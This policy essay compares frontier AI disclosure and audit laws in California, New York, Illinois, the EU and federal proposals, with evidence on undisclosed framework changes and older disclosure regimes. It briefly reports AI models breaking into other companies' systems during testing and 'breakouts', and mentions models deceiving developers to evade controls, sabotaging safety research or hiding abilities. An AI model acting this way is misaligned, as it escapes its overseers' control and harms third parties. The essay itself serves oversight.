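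The break-in at Hugging Face would have raised the same problem. Nobody died, so unless property damage exceeded $1 billion, the state definition could cover the incident only if a model used deception against its developer to get around controls. That behavior must also materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that its models had hacked another company without deceiving OpenAI. The incident would probably have been reportable under the EU Code, which lists cyberattacks among reportable cybersecurity breaches.

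The EU has a separate incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to listed harms.

No reporting deadline would have helped during the months when nobody noticed Anthropic's intrusions. The EU Code tries to address this problem by requiring companies to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs and to search sources such as media reports and incident databases.

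The contents of the reports differ too. The US states require the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and, in the reporting form, whether internal use was involved. A company following the EU Code must also report the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, and later a root-cause analysis and any related near misses. It must update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

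### What the company may withhold

California and New York let developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. This is better than letting developers redact without explanation, because a reader who sees "we removed two paragraphs on how we detect weight theft, because thieves could use them" knows that the company has such a procedure, and the attorney general knows what to ask for.

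The developer still decides which redactions are necessary, and neither act sets up a routine procedure for a state official to compare the redacted and original versions. The RAISE Act mentions rules that would require developers to send their frameworks to the state office, so New York could add such a check.

Under the EU Code, by contrast, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary. Companies have to publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A drafter can combine the two systems by requiring companies to send the full text to the regulator and publish a redacted version with reasons for the redactions.

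Like Illinois, California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will see only yearly reports of anonymized, aggregated incident information, which California must produce from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep a report anonymous.

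### What gives the words legal force

Large developers in both states must "implement" and "comply with" their published frameworks as well as write them. If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, it has broken the law, even though no law required the promise. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to delete the promise or replace it with wording such as "We may consult outside experts where appropriate", which is almost impossible to breach. Drafters can limit this by specifying what a framework must commit to, as well as which topics it must cover.

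Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that published a wrong figure from a competent testing firm would probably be safe. An executive who sincerely believed that staff had run a test, but never asked them, might fail the second condition.

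California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. By comparison, the AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The state penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no penalty under these acts for failing to, though other laws might still apply. A drafter should check that the penalty clause covers every company with a duty.

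Someone has to discover a false disclosure before it can be penalized. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers matter most for facts that leave no trace outside the company, such as its failure to run a test.

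SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a false claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

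The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, which Phillips-Robins and Singer think is likely because New York's existing protections may apply. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an Illinois improvement on California. The EU Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture and leaves legal protection to the EU's whistleblower directive.

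### Turning a vague sentence into a testable one

Suppose a developer writes, "We test our models rigorously." An employee may know that the company ran a single test with 20 questions, but the company can reply that it considers this rigorous. A prosecutor would have trouble proving the sentence false. An invented developer could write this instead:

> Between March 2 and March 13, 2026, we sent 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons to Model 4.1, build 302, with the same safeguards as the public version. Three outside biologists scored every answer using the attached guide. The model gave usable help 18 times (0.9%). Our framework permits release only if the measured rate is below 1%. We released build 302 on April 6.

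Server logs would show whether the requests ran on those dates and on that build. The biologists could dispute the stated number of answers they scored. If the company released build 310, the last sentence is false, and the test result may not apply to the product people are using.

The figures also let readers judge how strong the evidence is. If the requests were a random sample of those that matter, 18 failures in 2,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.4%. The company met its own rule, but the true rate could well be above 1%, and a regulator might ask why the rule doesn't account for this uncertainty. With no failures in a similar sample of 20 requests, the 95% upper limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If the company reported only "no failures", readers couldn't see that uncertainty.

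The developer has good reason not to publish the requests, which might help someone build a weapon, but it can send them to the regulator. The EU Code's minimum of five random samples would show the regulator whether the questions were serious, but would not be enough to check the failure rate. At a rate of 0.9%, the chance that five samples include even one failure is 1 − 0.991^5, or about 4%. To check the rate, the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for more samples.

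A precise statement can still mislead if the developer ran three tests and reported only the most flattering one, or worded its requests so poorly that the model had little chance to help. The duty should therefore cover every test relevant to the release decision, including those with unfavorable results. For each test, the developer should have to state the model version, the dates, the number and source of the test items, the scoring method, how it elicited the model's abilities, and the result. It should also have to state which risks named in its framework it did not test for.

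## What disclosure duties achieve and where they fail

SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of frontier AI disclosure without audits. In its first year, it has given outsiders grounds to accuse a developer of breaking published commitments, but no court or agency appears to have ruled on an accusation.

### The first year of SB 53

Developers had already published much of what the act requires. Twelve of them released safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, mostly before any law obliged them to. In January 2026, large developers became legally bound to follow their own frameworks.

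The first dispute came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without those safeguards.

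According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

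The Midas Project could compare the release with OpenAI's framework only because OpenAI had published it. But publication couldn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it at release and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A law that makes developers publish framework changes before they take effect should count such clarifications as changes.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check this kind of breach much more easily, since they can look for the document. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no enforcement action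 appears to have become public since.

Incident reporting has a weaker record. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI, which had lobbied against the act, then asked California to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

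Before SB 53 took effect, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the act's narrow definition of a protected whistleblower came from late amendments.

Ziosi and co-authors instead judge the act by its purpose, which they describe as producing evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage risk and letting public bodies verify their claims. Verification is still limited, and their report calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

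### Changes that developers did not announce

The best measurements so far come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of frameworks one commitment at a time. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

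The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of these, mentioned only the general type of commitment for another 134, and omitted 118. The undisclosed share is therefore 64% if general mentions don't count as disclosure, and 30% if they do.

Developers were also less likely to disclose changes that weakened a commitment. Under the strict reading, they failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Across twelve revisions, including four by xAI that came with no account of the changes, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes new commitments. If these count as improvements, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them, so it would be wrong to conclude that frameworks are simply getting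 weaker.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework. Zhu found that 60% of changes were undisclosed in the three revisions completed before the act took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the duty failed, but there is no sign that it helped. xAI's June 2026 revision made 44 material changes without a published explanation, so the attorney general would have reason to ask about them if the act covers the company.

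These numbers depend on judgment. Language models did most of the classifying, and when two other models reclassified a sample, their agreement with Zhu's decisions on whether a developer had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The overall rates were similar, however. The two models put the undisclosed share of the sample at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The broad finding therefore seems sound, even if individual classifications are disputable.

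A company can write a justification for changing its framework without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The easiest way to do most of this is to publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing all edits. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports form a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This is a good reason to expect few outright lies, but it gives less protection against omissions, which leave little in the record to contradict.

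### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies and topics than SB 53. Its researchers score each developer on 100 indicators of how it builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. They assessed ten companies for the first edition in 2023, and the best scores ranged from 47 to 54 (Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

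For the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models and the researchers prepared reports for another six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

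The fall of 18 points probably overstates the decline. The researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Comparing the same companies on the same questions would be more informative.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. This is probably because corporate buyers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

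A high score shows that a company answered the questions, but the researchers cannot check most of the answers against internal records. The scores also predate SB 53, so the next edition will be the first to show whether the new laws changed anything.

### AI washing

Companies engage in AI washing when they make false or inflated claims about their AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) counts among these practices calling a rule-based program "AI-powered", advertising a service as autonomous when people do part of the work, and publishing an ethics pledge with no policy or audit behind it. The last practice is the most relevant to frontier AI frameworks.

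The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought one of its first cases over false claims about AI against Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. Between 2019 and 2023 the company claimed that it used machine learning on its clients' personal data to choose investments, but it had never built the system it described. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Some of the false statements were in documents that it had to file with the SEC, so the company used a mandatory disclosure to mislead. An SEC inspection uncovered the false claims in 2021, when Delphia admitted that it had not used the data, but the company kept making similar claims in its marketing.

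The Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado relied on independent testing of the company's tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the testing found 53% on general-purpose text, barely better than guessing if half the samples were written by AI. The company had used a model suited to academic writing. The order that the commission finalized in August 2025 imposed no fine but requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims. Readers of its advertising could not have discovered the error without testing the tool themselves.

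Researchers have tried to find such claims in bulk by comparing what companies say about AI with what they do. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites Li's (2025) estimate that about 10.8% of quarterly observations for US public companies show a large gap between talk about AI and indicators such as patents and research spending. It also cites estimates of 12% to 15% for China.

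The study's data cover 4,892 listed Chinese firms and 88,412 company-quarters between 2019 and mid-2025. The first filter selected companies that were in the top 25% of their industry for how much they talked about AI but in the bottom 25% for AI investment. This left 21,847 company-quarters, or 25%, and experts then reviewed a sample of them. Regulators had confirmed a disclosure violation in 1,247 company-quarters, about 1.4% of the total.

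If the Chinese estimates are right, regulators confirmed only about one in ten suspicious cases. But a company that talks about AI more than it invests in it isn't necessarily lying. A retailer that buys a good AI system from a supplier may have no patents, few AI engineers and an accurate annual report. These methods are useful for deciding which companies to investigate, but someone still has to inspect the companies themselves.

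### What happened with older disclosure laws

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known success for disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grades from A to C for restaurants to display in their windows. Posting became mandatory at different times in different cities, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used these differences to study the grades' effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%.

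The health result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader collected better data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, and that illness then fell by a similar amount in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that restaurants responded to grades is stronger. Melissa Wong and colleagues (2015) found that after New York City introduced grades in 2010, restaurants became 35% more likely to score in the A range on an unannounced first inspection. Some of that improvement may reflect generous marking, since Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found widespread grade inflation in San Diego.

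In all of these places, a public inspector assigned the grade and the restaurant only had to display it. The best-known success of disclosure therefore involved publishing an inspection result, which is closer to an audit than to anything SB 53 requires.

By contrast, disclosure on credit card statements had little effect, even though it was accurate, personal and arrived with the bill. A 2009 US law required statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) studied 160 million accounts and compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of accounts paying the 36-month amount rose by about 0.4 percentage points, and total payments did not change detectably. The same law's direct limits on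 certain fees achieved much more. The researchers estimated that the law saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, mainly through these limits.

Disclosures that companies write themselves can be inaccurate, as food labels show. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Advocates of "nutrition labels for AI" may be copying a system with much weaker checks than they assume.

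### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against disclosure duties in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, the company presents it properly, and the recipient notices it, understands it and uses it to make a better decision. If each of those five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the disclosure would work only about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

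They also object that each disclosure is too long and that people receive far too many. Shortening a disclosure doesn't help much when the underlying choice is complicated. And because requiring disclosure is politically easy, lawmakers may never write a substantive rule.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement.

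Ryan Bubb, reviewing their later book in 2015, replied that better-designed disclosures can work and that the best design remains an open question. Another reply, from Shen and colleagues, is to write disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. The Midas Project played this role for OpenAI's framework. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman (2014) add that a company may improve its behavior because it expects scrutiny, even if hardly anyone reads the document.

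Companies don't always react to disclosure duties as lawmakers hope. After the United States required food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because declaring it was less risky for companies than omitting it. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable risk, leaving readers unable to tell which ones it takes seriously.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection applies most strongly to the notices that job applicants and borrowers receive. It is weaker against frontier AI frameworks because a few specialists can read all of them, though those specialists still need a way to check whether the statements are true.

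### When disclosure works

Disclosure works only if the people who read it can act on it. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, and a corporate customer can choose another AI supplier, but a job applicant can rarely choose which software an employer uses. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers can put much pressure on developers over training data either, because nearly all large models train on similar material from the internet. For catastrophic risks, the most important readers are officials who can demand evidence or impose penalties.

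The information disclosed must also suit its purpose. California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, requires developers to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain personal information. An artist or patient can't tell from this summary whether a model was trained on a particular file. Shen and colleagues point out that this person would need a way to query the dataset, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU's AI Act requires.

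Readers can compare companies only if the companies answer the same questions in the same format. AB 2013 lets each developer choose its own format, whereas the European Commission has issued a template for training-data summaries. The frontier frameworks cover the same topics but often define risk levels differently, so two companies can both report "high" risk and mean different things. A common table of tests, model versions and results would make these documents more useful without requiring identical safety policies.

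Finally, a company must face a real chance that someone will discover a false statement. If it cares only about money, lying pays when

gain from the false statement > probability of detection × penalty

If a violation has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of only $100,000. Reputational damage could cost a company much more, but only if the violation is detected. Higher fines, random inspections, and outside checks like the one on internal-control reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act all help deter violations.

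Enforcement of AB 2013 seems particularly weak. The legislature did not assign it to a specific agency, and the likely penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that truthfully lists copyrighted material could expose itself to a far more expensive lawsuit. Shen and colleagues observe that some developers may rationally decide not to comply.

### Warning signs

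Boilerplate is usually the easiest problem to spot. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the documentation of models whose weights anyone can download. The safety sections of these documents often contain general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures observed. The safety terms also vary more with the developer than with the model's technical characteristics, which suggests that companies reuse their own templates. A paragraph that would be equally true of a different model probably contains no evidence about the one it describes.

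Readers should also look for metrics that change or disappear between reports. Google DeepMind defined a threshold for AI research ability partly by progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. According to Zhu, the next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". A company may have good reasons to replace a measure, but it should report both measures for at least one release so that readers can see the effect of the change.

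Sometimes providers also remove the earlier text. Zhu found nine cases in which a provider had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, and two of those replacements made material changes. Anthropic published a changelog for its separate compliance framework but withdrew three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot compare the changelog with the texts it describes. A regulator should keep every version in its own public archive.

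Heavy redaction is harder to judge because some secrets are legitimate. But the number of tests, the failure rate and the test date would rarely help an attacker, so a developer that redacts them should have to give an especially good reason.

Another sign is that a company makes bold claims in advertising but cautious ones in documents with legal force. Wen and Guo describe this pattern among firms that exaggerate their AI. An investigator could compare a frontier developer's sales presentations with its transparency report. If salespeople promise that a model can work unsupervised for days but the report denies that it has long-range autonomy, the investigator should ask to see the tests behind both statements.

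## Deciding what the audit must examine

An outside audit deters false statements only if the auditor examines the facts behind them. If the law requires a review of only documents and procedures, even an excellent auditor can complete the audit without running the model.

### One claim, three examinations

Suppose a developer states, "Our model will not help make biological weapons." In its frontier AI framework, the developer promises to have outside biologists test every new model and not to release one that gives a beginner substantial help.

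A compliance auditor starts with what the company promised in its framework. The auditor asks for the biologists' contract, the test plan, the results and the name of the person who approved the release, then checks whether the biologists tested the same build that is on sale. A careful auditor should notice if the company tested an early version and released a later one. But the auditor has no reason to object if the test consisted of 50 textbook questions, because the company never promised a harder test.

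In an adequacy assessment, the assessor would probably reject the 50 questions because someone building a weapon is likely to need help with failed experiments more than with textbook facts. The assessor would also ask about dangers the test did not cover, such as users who disguise their purpose, customers who retrain the model, and thieves who copy the weights and remove the safeguards. The assessor's judgment covers the company's whole case for release but still rests largely on the company's own evidence, and two competent assessors could read the same file and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

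A system tester tries to get the help that the company says its model won't give. Getting one usable set of instructions disproves the claim, which remains unproven however many attempts fail. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 of a million similar requests could still succeed. Even this limit assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of real attackers, who will keep looking for new tricks and share the ones that work. The tester also learns nothing about whether the company would notice misuse or keep the same safeguards on next month's version.

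A drafter should want a test for this claim because it is about how the model behaves. A compliance audit could show that the company's account of its procedures is false without checking whether the model behaves as claimed.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The new duty in Illinois's SB 315 is better described as a compliance audit than as such a test, though many readers have assumed the law requires one. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it a "compliance audit" in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). PYMNTS reported in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* that the law forces companies to prove their most powerful systems are safe before release. The policy database Digital Policy Alert filed it as a "testing requirement" in *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB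 315)* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's final text requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". It does not require the auditor to test a model or the developer to prove that the model is safe.

"This Section" is Section 10, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risks and avoid false statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours. Legislators may have overlooked this, because Section 17, which lets companies comply with an equivalent federal law instead, requires that law to include audits of incident reporting "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois.

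The framework duty starts on January 1, 2028. The audit duty starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must hire an auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first summary until 2029.

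The auditor must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The act does not define substantial compliance, so a developer that kept 49 of its 50 commitments might qualify even if the one it broke concerned the biological weapons test. The auditor would still have to describe that breach if it was material, so the list of deviations is worth reading before the conclusion on compliance.

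The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how the developer appoints senior staff to carry out these duties and what power it gives them. This is probably the most demanding part of the audit. If a product manager can overrule the safety team a day before release, the framework may not mention it, but an auditor could find out by interviewing the manager and the team.

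The state might see no more of the report than the public does. The developer must send a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the version they can request is also "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public-records requests. Legislators therefore evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the act doesn't clearly entitle officials to receive them.

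A developer that refused to let an auditor test its model would have a plausible defense. The only materials that the act names are unredacted documents, and its security rules on note-taking and copying suit reading documents better than testing a model. The auditor's one argument for testing is that the ban on materially false or misleading statements is part of Section 10, so the audit arguably has to cover whether the biological weapons claim is true, and the auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. But a false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and an auditor can judge those grounds from the company's records.

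### When the developer writes its own criteria

The missing test matters most when the framework is vague. Under the Illinois law, one developer might promise to release a model only if outside experts measure a failure rate below 1% on 2,000 requests about biological weapons, while another promises to "consider biological risks before release". The first developer's auditor would need the test records, the scoring guide and perhaps a sample of answers to rescore, which makes the audit fairly technical. The second developer's auditor would need little more than the minutes of a meeting where the risks were discussed.

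If the first developer measures 1.1% and releases anyway, the published report should list a material deviation. The act also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the company could have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The second developer could release a more dangerous model and get a clean report. Customers comparing the two reports would then choose the company with the more dangerous model.

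An audit thus increases the existing incentive to write commitments that nobody can break. The EU Code's measurable risk tiers and New York's requirement for detail partly offset this incentive, because a company that uses one framework worldwide would bring those details to its Illinois audit. This helps only while those other rules stay in force, and only on the subjects they cover.

Even an audit limited to compliance would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics interpreted the same safeguard rule differently. An auditor could have examined internal records to see how staff understood the rule before the release, and what evidence they had about the model's autonomy. The report would at least have given the public an outsider's interpretation of the rule, though not an assessment of whether the safeguards were good enough.

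Drafters can reduce the incentive to write vague commitments, with little added burden, by requiring the auditor to list every commitment too unclear to check. They can also require the auditor to say whether the evidence supports each important safety claim in a transparency report. This second duty would extend the audit beyond the framework to the statements that customers actually read.

### How California dropped audits

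The Illinois clause closely resembles one in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models. The bill went through the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, and the committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), sets out amendments that added third-party audits starting in 2028. By the time the California Legislature passed the bill in August, it had moved the start of the audits to 2026 and given the attorney general access to the unredacted report.

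SB 1047 also called for a yearly compliance audit, but it required more of developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version sent to the governor, required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to be able to shut a model down completely. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. An auditor checking compliance with those duties would have had to consider how dangerous the model was. The same kind of audit clause covers much less in Illinois because developers' duties there are mostly to write, publish and follow a policy.

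Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53* (2025), he mainly criticized the bill for covering models based on their size and cost rather than where people use them. He then convened a group of experts, who in March 2025 asked lawmakers to consider independent third-party evaluation of models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025).

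Drafts of SB 53 in 2025 required audits, but the final act did not. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. If the audit duty had survived, the auditor would have worked mainly from the company's own policies, as in Illinois.

Legislators returned to audits in 2026. Illinois legislators adopted an audit requirement on May 29, before the summer's break-ins made the subject urgent. The California legislature later passed SB 813, which deals with the qualifications of independent auditors (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). In December, it received a bill that would put evaluators inside the companies.

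### Bills that ask whether safeguards are adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO that a very large developer hires would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This assessment would be separate from the yearly compliance audit.

The compliance audit would be stronger than the Illinois one if federal officials wrote specific minimum requirements for frameworks. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the requirements, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The auditor would then check the company against rules that the company did not write. If the official required frameworks only to "address biological risk", little would change, but requiring them to set a measurable release threshold would make every later audit more useful.

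For the adequacy assessment, the bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor way to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $200 billion and it has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if another $50 million in safeguards would halve the risk. A better rule would also require any further safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent, as British workplace law does when it requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The bill's test also requires an estimate of the model's benefits, which will come mainly from the developer.

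An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a renewable final order lasting up to 90. In Illinois, by contrast, an alarming audit report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version. The federal bill is less clear about inadequate safeguards that create no immediate danger. Developers must retain an IVO, but Rep. Trahan's office describes no duty to fix what the IVO finds.

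The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier discussion draft from June, defines an "audit and assessment" as one review in which an IVO both audits compliance and assesses whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It uses the same comparison of benefits and risks. The joint definition helps readers because a company could not advertise that it had passed the audit unless an outsider had considered its safeguards. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft. Both federal proposals would override state laws like the one in Illinois.

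California's ASSURE Act (AB 1) would rely on the continuous presence of evaluators at large AI developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that handled SB 1047 and SB 53, introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026), the state would assign these "embedded evaluators", and developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, describes the bill in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and reports that the state's justice department is a co-sponsor.

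An evaluator inside the company could see a risk assessment while staff can still act on it, whereas a yearly auditor may arrive months after the release. Early access would have been valuable in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test of an unreleased model. But an evaluator working daily with the safety team could also come to share its assumptions. Embedding an evaluator also does not guarantee that anyone outside the company runs a test. The developer performs the risk assessment, and Bauer-Kahan's office describes the evaluators' job as "independent oversight", which could mean anything from reading that assessment to repeating it. The final text should specify which tests the evaluators may run themselves and which they must run.

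### The two EU routes

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes through the EU's conformity assessment: internal control by the provider and assessment by a notified body.

Providers in seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring and credit scoring, assess themselves. They check their own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and sign the declaration of conformity. In biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may do the same only if it has fully applied harmonized standards (official European standards that give a presumption of conformity) or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment. A vendor of hiring software can assess itself even if no standard exists, in which case it decides for itself what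 counts as compliance.

AI safety components in products such as medical devices go through the assessment that already applies to the product. Under the Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute, that assessment must cover the AI Act's technical requirements and the provider's quality management system.

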